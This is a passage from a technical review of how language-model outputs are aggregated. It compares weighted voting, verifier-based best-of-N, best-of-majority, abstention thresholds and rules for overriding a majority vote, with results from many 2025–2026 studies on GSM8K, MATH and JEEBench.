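Cobbe and colleagues' experiments suggest how many of the top-ranked candidates should vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions per problem, letting the top three to five vote gave the best results. With 3,200 solutions, the best number was about 30, which is under 1% of the total. A larger batch contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, but it also contains more correct ones near the top, and in a vote among 30 these can outnumber a few high-scoring wrong ones. Excluding most of the batch still gives better results, presumably because the verifier can reliably rule out poor solutions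 even when it can't rank the best ones.

Uesato and colleagues gained less from weighted voting. With 96 solutions per problem, it lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with best-of-N for their fine-tuned generator, and by slightly more for generators trained with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting with a process reward model (PRM), a verifier trained on labels for individual steps, and found no noticeable improvement over best-of-N on MATH.

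These results fit together if the benefit depends on how much information the vote adds to the verifier's scores. Li and colleagues' small verifier was much worse than the vote on GSM8K with the strongest generator, so the vote counts added a lot of information that the verifier lacked. Uesato and colleagues' verifier was as large as the generator and already much better than the vote. Lightman and colleagues' PRM also clearly beat the vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates, so it showed no sign of the weakness that voting protects against.

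The way a verifier computes its scores may also have mattered. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step pulls the score towards zero. If most wrong solutions score near zero and most right ones near one, the weighted vote is close to a vote among the top candidates and will usually agree with best-of-N. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't settle them. Li and colleagues trained their verifier on different amounts of data and tested it on the same solutions from their strongest generator, but the verifier alone remained much less accurate than the majority vote. Their test therefore doesn't show whether combining the two helps less once the verifier is more accurate than the vote.

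### Learning how much a score is worth

The weighted vote counts a solution with a score of 0.8 as exactly twice as valuable as one with 0.4, but nothing guarantees that this is the right exchange rate. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the weights from probability theory. They suppose in turn that each answer is the true one. If B is true, all of B's solutions are correct and all the others are wrong. They then ask how probable the observed answers and scores would be, and choose the answer that makes them most probable. The result is a weighted vote in which a solution with score s gets the weight

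ln [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + ln [q(K − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term measures how much more often correct solutions receive that score than wrong ones do. The second term is the weight of a vote before its score is considered, where q is the generator's chance of solving the problem on a single try and K is the number of different answers. If the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, this term is ln 3, so each vote, without its score, makes its answer three times as likely relative to the others.

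If the scores are accurate probabilities for the problem, the two terms combine into ln(s / (1 − s)) + ln(K − 1), which is the log-odds vote with a different zero point. A score now counts against an answer when it is below 1/K, the probability that a random guess among the answers is correct. With three answers, a score of 0.4 therefore counts in favour, whereas the simple log-odds vote counts it against. In the worked example, B still wins with 4.6, against 2.9 for C and −4.2 for A.

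The derivation assumes that the solutions are independent and that every wrong answer is equally likely. A confidently wrong majority breaks the second assumption, because one mistake accounts for most of the errors. The scores aren't independent either. If the verifier overlooks the missing 15 miles in one solution, it will probably overlook them in all fifty, but the formula treats those fifty high scores as separate pieces of evidence. The weights are therefore optimal when errors are scattered, but they overcount the evidence for a wrong answer that many solutions share.

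Kuang and colleagues tested two simple weights, s − b and ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(b / (1 − b)). In both, a score below b counts against an answer. They chose b using 1,000 MATH problems with known answers, or 100 for tests on MATH-500. They tried five generators and seven verifiers. All the verifiers were PRMs, but the method uses only one score per solution, so it could equally take an outcome score. With the s − b weight, the best b was above zero for every generator, so letting poor solutions count against their answers helped.

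The gain depended on the verifier. With 32 solutions to each MATH problem, using the log-odds version instead of raw scores as weights raised average accuracy from 59.6% to 62.1% for one PRM, but accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.0% for another. Across all 35 pairs of models, the log-odds version overtook the raw-score vote with about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500.

A more elaborate version that estimated every part of the formula from data usually did worse than the simple ones. The best weights varied widely from problem to problem, and for most verifiers the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average. Kuang and colleagues also tried and failed to train a model to predict the right weights for each problem. Weights fitted to each problem using the answer key would have reached 65.8% with the first PRM, so a single set of weights leaves some of the verifier's information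 unused.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses one adjustable number to balance the two sources. It concerns models that answer questions about images, and it combines votes and scores to produce training rewards, but the rule would work for choosing answers too. Each answer gets the total S + w ln f, where S is a judge's score for the answer and f is its share of the votes. A rarer answer a therefore outranks a more common answer b when

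S(a) − S(b) > w ln [f(b) / f(a)].

The ordinary weighted vote is the special case in which S is the logarithm of the average score and w is 1. The researchers chose w using separate data, before adapting the model to each new task, and set it to 1 for recognising objects and 1.25 for answering questions. If S is the log-odds of the scores in the worked example, raising w from 1 to 1.25 changes the answer from C to B, by a narrow margin.

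### Exact scores and rare answers

All these weighted votes let popularity make up for a lower score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that this can fail even when the scores are exact. Suppose the best answer has a score of 1 and the generator produces it 15% of the time, while a half-right answer has a score of 0.5 and appears 50% of the time. Weighting by score gives the best answer 0.15 and the half-right answer 0.25, so the half-right answer wins however many solutions the generator writes. Squaring the scores first would fix this case, because the half-right answer would drop to 0.125, but it would fail again if the best answer appeared only 10% of the time. For any fixed way of turning scores into weights, the best answer can be too rare to win.

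The example depends on partial credit. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, an exact verifier scores every wrong solution zero, so a weighted vote picks the right answer if at least one solution is right. But real outcome verifiers aren't exact, and if one gives a common wrong answer 0.5 because it fails to detect the error, the arithmetic is the same as in the example.

Di and colleagues also proved that best-of-N has the opposite weakness. In the worst case, its expected loss grows with the square root of the number of candidates until it levels off. This happens because a low average error limits how wrong a verifier can be on common answers, which make up much of the average, but allows large errors on rare ones. Suppose the average squared error is 0.01. An answer that makes up 10% of the solutions can have a squared error of at most 0.1, so its score is off by no more than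 about 0.32. An answer that makes up 0.1% of the solutions could have a completely wrong score without raising the average above 0.01.

The best-of-majority rule first discards every answer whose share of the votes is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In the worked example, a threshold of 20% removes C, and the rule returns B because it scores higher than A. Despite its name, the rule can overturn a majority of any size if a higher-scoring answer also passes the threshold, because votes no longer matter after that step.

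Di and colleagues proved that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than best-of-majority, apart from constant factors. But the proof sets the threshold at three quarters of the right answer's probability, which nobody knows in advance, so their experiments used fixed thresholds. They scored solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the AceMath verifier. On MATH-500, with 500 solutions to each problem, best-of-N got 83.6% right and the plain vote 86.4%. Best-of-majority got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The highest threshold tested, 1.5%, did best, solving five more problems than the vote. Most of the practical benefit came from avoiding best-of-N's mistakes.

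### Keeping a majority that holds half the votes

A more cautious approach uses the verifier only when the generator seems unsure. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, tested a rule that accepts any answer with at least half the votes and otherwise uses best-of-N. In the worked example, A has six of the ten votes, so the rule returns A without using the scores.

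This rule prevents a bad verifier from overruling a correct majority, but it also prevents a good one from overruling a wrong answer with at least half the votes, however low that answer's scores. It can help only when the wrong answer leads with less than half the votes.

Han and colleagues' second rule has no such cutoff. It rescales the average scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, does the same for the vote counts, and averages the two. In the example, this gives 0.5 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.5 for C. Because of the rescaling, a new answer with no chance of winning can still change the result. If an eleventh solution reached a new answer, D, with a score of 0, A would rise to 0.61 and B only to 0.59, so A would win instead of B. The ordinary weighted vote doesn't have this problem, since adding a zero leaves every sum unchanged.

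Both rules did better than the plain vote and best-of-N in tests with three PRMs on MATH and GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated 128 solutions to each problem. All 128 reached the right answer on more than half of the 500 MATH problems, and none did on roughly 100, so the choice of rule mattered only for the rest.

Within that remainder, the plain vote reliably found the right answer when it appeared more than 60 times. The vote often failed when the right answer appeared fewer than 20 times, though the PRM alone could still find some of those answers. But the PRM made mistakes on problems where the vote was right, and the two combined rules avoided many of those mistakes. The averaging rule did better than the half-the-votes rule when the right answer appeared between 20 and 40 times. Han and colleagues warn that their rules may not help, and could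 even do harm, where the vote performs poorly, which is also where a wrong majority is most likely.

### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when the evidence for its chosen answer is weak. Uesato and colleagues had the system decline when the selected solution's score fell below a threshold. In the worked example, if the weighted vote chooses B, the selected solution has a score of 0.7, so the system would decline at a threshold of 0.8.

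On GSM8K, the fine-tuned generator had an error rate of 14.1% when it answered every question. Declining the 30% of questions with the lowest scores reduced the error rate on the rest to 2.7%, and declining half reduced it to 1.5%. These figures are for a process reward model, but an outcome reward model also reduced the error rate roughly fivefold when 30% of questions were declined.

If the system answers all of 1,000 questions, it makes 141 errors. If it declines 300, it makes about 19 errors on the other 700, so it avoids 122 errors but withholds 178 correct answers. If it declines another 200, it avoids only about 11 more errors and withholds about 189 more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

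Declining worked less well for a generator trained only on whether its final answers were right. When 30% of questions were declined, its error rate fell by a factor of three instead of five. Uesato and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier's score depends partly on whether the steps are sound, and this generator more often reached right answers through faulty steps. They say the effect needs further investigation.

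To decline a fixed share of questions, the system only needs scores that correctly rank answers across different problems. Scores from pairwise training may not do this. If the system instead declines based on how much harm an error would do, the scores must also be accurate probabilities. For example, if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining counts as zero, the system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

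Even if scores are accurate across individual solutions, the selected solution's score may be too high, because best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. Suppose all 100 candidates for a problem are wrong, and each independently has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.9. There is an 87% chance that at least one does, in which case best-of-N selects a wrong solution with a score above 0.9. The threshold for abstaining should therefore come from a trial run on problems with known answers, using the same generator, number of candidates and selection rule as the finished system.

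*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses such a trial run to guarantee a limit on errors. The system takes a weighted vote and measures confidence by the winner's share of the total weight, which is 50% for B in the worked example (2.1 out of 4.2). It answers only if this share exceeds a threshold. A statistical method called conformal risk control sets the threshold by looking for the lowest one that keeps errors on the labelled problems under a chosen target, with a small safety margin because the sample is limited. The guarantee covers the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. It holds on average, and only if new problems resemble the labelled ones.

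They also proved that declining raises accuracy on the answered questions if correct winners pass the threshold more often than wrong winners do, and otherwise leaves it unchanged or lowers it. In Uesato and colleagues' test, with 30% of questions declined, about 79% of the right answers passed but only 13% of the wrong ones, which explains the large improvement.

On GSM8K, Gu and colleagues report 82.3% accuracy for the plain vote and 87.4% for the weighted vote. Declining to answer fewer than 5% of the questions raised the weighted vote's accuracy to 90.1% on the rest, and the expected rate of wrong answers stayed below the 10% target. By these figures, at least about 64% of the declined questions would have received a wrong answer.

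The winner's share can miss a confidently wrong majority. If all ten solutions reach the same wrong answer and the verifier scores each at 0.1, that answer holds 100% of the weight, and the system gives it with full confidence. A threshold on the score itself, set above 0.1, would make the system abstain. A good verifier lowers the wrong answer's share when a few solutions reach the right answer, but when none do, only low scores can indicate that the answer is wrong.

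## When overturning the vote corrects more answers than it spoils

An override replaces the majority answer with a different one. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Swapping one wrong answer for another makes no difference to accuracy. With R rescues and D regressions over N problems,

change in accuracy = (R − D) / N.

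A verifier can look useful when only the wrong majority answers it corrects are counted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, tested one on planning disaster-response workflows, where a model has to choose software tools and route information between them. The verifier corrected 90 wrong majority decisions but overturned 175 right ones.

A verifier that chooses among existing candidates can't produce a new answer, which limits both counts. R, the number of answers it corrects, can't exceed the number of problems where the vote is wrong but some candidate is right. D, the number it spoils, can't exceed the number where the vote is right but the candidates disagree. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state this as a two-sided bound in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They sampled four solutions per problem from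 small models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the mathematics questions of JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The table counts a problem once for each model that attempted it.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,170 | 976 | 772 |
| All readable answers agree | 867 | 375 | 78 |
| Candidates disagree, vote right | 185 | 190 | 143 |
| Candidates disagree, vote wrong, a right candidate exists | 71 | 121 | 138 |
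| Candidates disagree, none right | 47 | 290 | 413 |
| Most a selector can lose | 15.8 points | 19.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Most a selector can gain | 6.1 points | 12.4 points | 17.9 points |

On GSM8K, there are 2.6 correct majority votes a selector could spoil for every wrong one it could fix, so it improves accuracy only if its override rate on the fixable errors is more than 2.6 times its rate on the correct votes. On JEEBench, the two groups are almost the same size, so a much cruder verifier could improve accuracy.

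### A right answer has to be among the candidates

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, by Terry Ma and Aidan Zhang, measures how often a right candidate exists on hard problems. They took 30 questions from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026 and sampled 16 solutions to each from three open reasoning models: R1-8B (a small DeepSeek model), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 solutions was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would gain 9.3 points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 solutions in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%).

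A method that writes new answers could also fix some of the rest. Ma and Zhang compared three such methods. In each, they collected eight more attempts at the problem and overrode the vote only if at least k of them agreed on a different answer. The attempts were new solutions from the same model, Python programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran, or solutions from one of the other two models (a "helper"). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each helper row averages three pairs of models.

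| Source of the eight attempts | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning from the same model barely helped, since the new solutions come from the same lopsided distribution. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new solutions repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and the solutions were scattered across different answers in another 60%. Enough of them agreed on a different answer to override the vote in only 4.5% of cases.

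Using the same model to write programs worked best. With k = 5, the programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Raising k to 6 removed all the observed regressions and lost only 0.22 rescues per 100 cases. Running the code seems to matter, not just writing it. In a side test with gpt-oss-20b, executing the programs added 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print produced no overrides. This is weak evidence, though, because the test had overrides on only five distinct questions.

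Requiring more agreement always reduces regressions because it reduces overrides of every kind, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining overrides more reliable. With the more accurate helpers, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8. Unanimous overrides occurred on only five questions, too few to show whether unanimity made overrides less reliable or the drop was due to chance.

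Adding solutions from a helper model made R1-8B more accurate, but voting among the helper's solutions alone was more accurate still. Qwen3-30B raised R1-8B's accuracy by 14.0 points at k = 5, the largest gain in the study, yet a vote among Qwen3-30B's eight solutions, without R1-8B's sixteen, scored 0.4 points higher. With gpt-oss-20b as the helper, R1-8B gained 7.1 points and still ended up 1.3 points below a vote among the helper's eight solutions. When Ma and Zhang combined the two stronger models, with either one as the helper, they couldn't establish any improvement over Qwen3-30B alone.

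The baseline to beat is therefore the stronger model by itself rather than the weaker model's vote, even when the stronger model acts as a judge. In a side test, gpt-oss-120b chose among R1-8B's five most common answers. This lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the development questions but raised it by 4.9 points on the test questions. A fair test would also have gpt-oss-120b solve the problems itself.

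### How strong the evidence must be

Even when one of the candidate answers is right, the vote is evidence against it, so a verdict has to be strong enough to outweigh the vote. To work out how strong, Agrawal and colleagues counted how often a candidate answer was right on a development set of GSM8K problems, given how many of the four votes it had. The odds in the last column are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

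| Votes out of four | Chance of being right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.107 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 3.50 |

Now suppose a verifier returns a verdict E on a candidate, such as "sound". Its likelihood ratio is

Λ = P(E | candidate right) / P(E | candidate wrong).

By Bayes' rule, the candidate's odds after the verdict are its old odds multiplied by Λ. If a verifier calls 80% of right candidates sound and 10% of wrong ones, Λ is 8, and the verdict makes the odds eight times as high. Write ρ(v) for the odds of a candidate with v votes. Agrawal and colleagues prefer a challenger with c votes to a majority answer with m votes when ρ(c) × Λ is greater than ρ(m), which means

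Λ > ρ(m) / ρ(c).

To overturn a 3–1 split, the ratio has to exceed 32.4 (3.50 / 0.107, calculated before rounding). In a 2–1–1 split, a single-vote answer needs a ratio above 9.7 to overtake the leader. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough. The first two thresholds are high mainly because an answer that appears once in four tries is wrong nine times in ten.

The required ratio of 32.4 is stricter than Bayes' rule requires. It compares the challenger's odds after the verdict with the majority's odds before it, but two different answers can't both be right, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. A ratio of 20 would raise the single-vote answer's odds to about 2.1, a 68% chance of being right. That leaves at most 32% for the majority, so the challenger is clearly more likely to be right, yet the criterion would still keep the majority answer. If a wrong challenger is equally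 likely to pass whichever other answer is right, the break-even ratio for these figures is 77.8 / 9.7, or about 8. For the 2–1–1 split, it's about 5.3. A verifier that meets Agrawal and colleagues' criterion is therefore safe under these assumptions, but one that falls a little short may still be worth using.

### The same procedure with a weak and a strong checker

Agrawal and colleagues tested the criterion by running one procedure with two different checkers. Their problems came in pairs, an original and a version with one condition changed. The generators were Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, plus Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

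If the four solutions to a problem agreed, the system kept their answer and stopped. Otherwise it made one call to the checker, showing it one solution for each distinct answer but not the vote counts. The checker's instructions were to quote every given that a solution relied on, state whether the solution had used it as stated, test each condition the method needed, and then call the solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then accepted a sound candidate with no flagged lines, choosing the one with the most votes if there were several and keeping the majority answer if there were none.

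In the first arm, the generator checked its own solutions, while in the second the checker was always gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. The comparison also includes Universal Self-Consistency, an earlier method in which the generator reads its own four solutions and picks the most consistent. In the last arm, the free-form one, gpt-oss-120b reads the same candidates as in the structured arm, reasons without a set format, and picks one or none. The figures in brackets are rescues and regressions.

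| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 89.3% (19, 9) | 56.8% (34, 30) | 22.0% (32, 47) |
| Generator checks itself | 85.1% (18, 57) | 54.1% (28, 50) | 21.8% (33, 50) |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured | 93.5% (61, 2) | 62.3% (59, 1) | 27.5% (28, 1) |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form | 94.1% (67, 1) | 66.0% (99, 5) | 36.7% (98, 0) |
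| Coverage of four samples | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Changing only the checker turned a loss into a gain on all three benchmarks. The self-checker judged 57.0% of correct GSM8K candidates sound, but also 36.5% of incorrect ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.6. On MATH-500 the ratio was 1.3. Adding a "flawed" verdict on the majority's solution raises these ratios to at most 2.3 and 1.7, still far below what is needed to overturn any untied vote, even by the looser break-even figures. In 83% of 41 sampled self-checks, the generator discussed the changed condition in writing and then approved the solution that misused it, so the failures mostly didn't come from overlooking the relevant text.

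*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verifier calls on the same candidate aren't independent. If they were, eight "sound" verdicts with a ratio of 1.6 each would multiply to about 43, enough to overturn a 3–1 split. Taking the majority of several calls instead amplifies whatever most calls conclude, so if a verifier usually approves a certain mistake, repetition makes the approval more certain.

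*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found the same weakness in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters prompted to verify their own solutions. When the verifier and the vote chose different answers and exactly one was right, the verifier was right in only 12.5% to 21.4% of GSM8K cases and 3.6% to 33.3% of MATH-500 cases. Self-verification hurt the larger models less, but mostly because they disagreed with the vote less often. The 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the vote on 30 of 150 GSM8K questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model disagreed on 8.

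The "sound" verdicts of gpt-oss-120b had likelihood ratios of 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench. The ratio determines whether acting on a verdict does more good than harm, but how often the method can act depends on the share of right candidates that pass. On JEEBench, the checker passed only 0.5% of wrong candidates but also only 25% of right ones. Its "sound" verdicts were therefore very trustworthy but rare, and the structured method made only 28 of 138 possible rescues.

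Free-form judging beat the structured form on every benchmark, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues had set out to test the structured form, and they report this as a negative result. They checked whether their acceptance rule was too strict, but loosening it to allow a flagged line changed nothing, because a sound verdict almost never came with one. When required to certify every given and condition, the checker stopped certifying right solutions as the problems got harder, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The structured form did cause fewer regressions on MATH-500, one compared with five for free-form judging, which could matter where spoiling a right answer is much worse than missing a fix.

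Most of the structured method's overrides didn't overturn a strong majority. On MATH-500, 67 of its 72 overrides came from ties or from splits where the leader had at most two votes. Across the three benchmarks, it overturned 27 majorities of three to one, with 22 rescues and 3 regressions. For GSM8K and MATH-500, Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated the threshold for overturning a 3–1 majority from each benchmark's candidates and got 51.9 and 27.9, both above the checker's ratio for a sound verdict. Yet the 3–1 overrides on these two benchmarks produced 15 rescues and 2 regressions. The criterion's extra strictness probably explains part of this. The rule also overturned a 3–1 majority only when the majority's solution had failed the check, and the ratio for a sound verdict doesn't account for that additional evidence.

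### The ratio has to hold where the vote is close

A verifier's average accuracy can be misleading because, on many of the problems it gets right, its verdict can't change the majority vote. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) isolated the problems where it can. He sampled seven solutions to each problem, marked them right or wrong, and then replaced one mark with the verifier's verdict. This can change the majority only if three or four of the seven solutions were right.

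When gpt-4o-mini wrote the solutions and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash verified them, accuracy on the 59 close cases rose by 24.2 points. When the models swapped roles, it fell by 11.2 points. In a small coding test, a verifier that was right 87% of the time overall was right on only 36% of the close cases, and accuracy on them fell by 24.5 points. The test had only 14 close cases, from nine tasks, so the size of that drop is unreliable.

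Shu's procedure needs the answer key, so it's a diagnostic and not a way to choose answers. It also exaggerates the danger. When he reanalysed the role-swapped case with ordinary vote counting, which counts different wrong answers separately instead of as a single bloc, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. The lesson is that anyone estimating a verifier's likelihood ratio should do it on problems where the candidates disagree, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

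### Missing controls, and what carries over to a trained verifier

Agrawal and colleagues list a vote among eight samples as one of two controls they didn't run. It would show whether the tokens used for checking would have been more useful for drawing extra samples. They think this unlikely, since going from three samples to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks, while the free-form judge added 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7. The free-form judge used 21% to 69% more tokens than the vote, and the structured method used 44% to 100% more.

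The other, more serious missing control is that they never had gpt-oss-120b answer the problems directly. This would prove little on the altered problems, because each one entered the test set only after gpt-oss-120b and another model had both solved it. The original problems were not filtered this way, and the free-form judge still beat the vote on them by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points. But coverage on the MATH-500 originals was only 70.1%, and no selector can score higher than that. Althoubi's reasoning models got about 95% of MATH-500 right on a single try. gpt-oss-120b alone would very likely do much better than any selector choosing among the small models' candidates, just as Ma and Zhang's stronger models did.

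*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared five verifiers on the same candidate answers to questions about videos, to separate skill at selecting answers from skill at answering the questions. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates. Whether a verifier beat the vote depended first on how close the vote already was to its ceiling, and second on the verifier's strength. Some of the gains did come from selection, including 7.94 points over the vote on one benchmark for a verifier from a different model.

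Agrawal and colleagues used a prompted general model as their checker, without training an outcome reward model, but the accounting, the bounds and the likelihood ratio apply to both. For a trained scorer, one can calculate the ratio by picking a cutoff and dividing the share of right candidates that score above it by the share of wrong candidates that do. Kuang and colleagues found that the best way to turn scores into vote weights varied between pairs of generators and verifiers, so the ratio needs measuring for the pair in use.

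These numbers don't carry over. gpt-oss-120b compares the candidates side by side and can work the problem out before giving its verdict, so a small scorer that reads one solution at a time may have a much lower ratio. Still, the fact that self-checking failed doesn't show that a trained verifier has to be larger than the generator, because training on final answers adds information that a prompt doesn't. Uesato and colleagues' outcome verifier was the same size as its generator and clearly beat the vote, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* cites work in which a trained verifier beats voting at about the scale where the paper's own prompted verifiers failed.

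A trained scorer usually can't answer the question itself, so there is no "verifier alone" baseline. The nearest equivalent is spending the same money on a better generator or more samples.

### Strong generators leave less to fix

Agrawal and colleagues chose small generators because larger ones left almost nothing to correct on GSM8K. With three models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the vote was right on 96.9% of problems, and at least one candidate was right on 99.0%, so a perfect verifier would gain 2.1 points. The four solutions disagreed on only 88 of 1,170 problems, and 24 of those had a wrong vote and a right candidate. They didn't run the checker on the larger models' solutions.

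*Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports the same pattern for six models on four benchmarks. On average, coverage with 32 samples was 14.4 points higher than the accuracy of a single solution. The gap was largest for small models on hard benchmarks and smallest for strong models that already scored near the maximum. A plain vote already closes part of this gap, so the gap overstates what a verifier could add.

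A verifier has room to improve on the vote again when the problems get harder. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) studied gpt-oss-120b on a 50-problem set from the AIMO 3 mathematics competition. A typical run, with a vote among eight samples, scored about 39, and the best run scored 42. Coverage, the number of problems with at least one correct sample, was about 45.5 with 20 samples per problem and about 49 with 100. Some of the gap between the vote scores and coverage comes from the extra samples, but correct answers were also being outvoted. So whether a verifier can help depends on how hard the problems are for the particular generator, not on whether that generator is weak in general.

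No selector can correct a unanimous error, because it has no other answer to choose. This hardly mattered on the small models' GSM8K solutions, where unanimous answers were right 98.0% of the time. On JEEBench, only 78 of 772 cases were unanimous, but 46.2% of those answers were wrong, so unanimity was a very weak sign of correctness. Agrawal and colleagues' system accepted all of these answers without checking them. Checking them could have given the system a reason to decline to answer.

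As models improve, confidently wrong majorities may make up more of their remaining errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question of the American law school admission test. On one large set of past questions, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions, and they typically repeated their wrong answers all five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected the first answer on 18 of 1,037 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Two errors can coincide more easily on multiple-choice questions like these than on problems with an open numerical answer, so the pattern may be weaker in mathematics.

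### Learning when to accept a minority answer

A gate can decide case by case whether to override the vote, instead of applying a fixed threshold, but it needs evidence beyond the vote count. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested a gate that used only agreement. It drew a few samples, returned the leading answer if its share was high enough, and otherwise took a vote among 64. Compared with always voting among 64, the gate saved computation but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, recovering 0.8% of the available improvement for one small model and −1.6% for another.

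*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) gets more evidence from the generator itself, and its simplest version needs no training. It starts from the original vote and collects two more sets of answers. For the first, the model restates what the problem is asking before solving it. For the second, the model reworks the problem from the interpretation behind one of the two leading answers, the majority answer or the runner-up (the challenger). Each of the three sets contributes the logarithm of the challenger's count divided by the majority's, with 1 added to both counts to avoid zeros. The two new sets count for less if many of their answers match neither leading answer. The challenger wins only if the total is above zero.

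In one example from Cai and colleagues, the original vote favoured the majority answer 18 to 4, which contributed −1.34. The restated solutions favoured the challenger 13 to 8, worth up to +0.44, and the reworked ones favoured it 4 to 0, worth up to +1.61, so the rule switched to the challenger. They found no case with a net loss across three model families and three benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from about 78.5% to 82.5%, roughly 22% of the possible gain. They also tried asking the model to review its own answers and ranking solutions by the model's internal activations, but those methods often lowered accuracy.

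*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a gate to decide when to override a majority vote. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and then debated for two rounds. In 686 cases the debate ended two against one, and in 175 of these the lone model was right. The gate is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning, whether the minority held its position, and whether it introduced new arguments. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by grading the reasoning. The gate estimates the chance that the minority is right and overrides the vote if that chance is above a threshold.

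The trained gate made 39 correct overrides and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 points. GPT-4o, reading the same debates and ruling directly, made 70 correct overrides and 94 wrong ones, a loss of 1.37 points. By He and colleagues' count, the minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits and not right in the other 511. Overriding therefore helps only if a judge sides with the minority more than 2.9 times (511 / 175) as often when the minority is right as when it is not. This likelihood ratio was 2.2 for GPT-4o, which sided with the minority in 40% of the cases where it was right and 18% of the others. It was about 13 for the trained gate, which did so in 22% and 1.8%.

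The 1.71-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues picked a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they reported the gain. One benchmark had only 33 splits to tune on, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points, though that threshold was also chosen in hindsight. The gate did best on GSM8K, with 11 correct overrides and no wrong ones.

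Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, trained a language model for a similar task. Their system compares several solutions step by step, finds where they diverge, and has the model judge only the few steps after each split. Each training example pairs a correct branch with an incorrect one. The correct branch is the more common one in only some of the pairs, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the more common branch.

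On GSM8K, the system kept 97.28% of right majority answers and recovered 65.35% of right answers that had been outvoted. At those rates, it corrects more answers than it spoils as long as there are fewer than about 24 right majorities for each outvoted right answer. An ordinary judge model kept 89.60% and recovered 6.70%, so it would help only if outvoted right answers outnumbered right majorities by more than 1.5 to 1. The trained system's gain over the vote shrank as the generators improved. For solutions from a debate among agents, the gain was 3.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 1.6 with a Qwen model of the same size and 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

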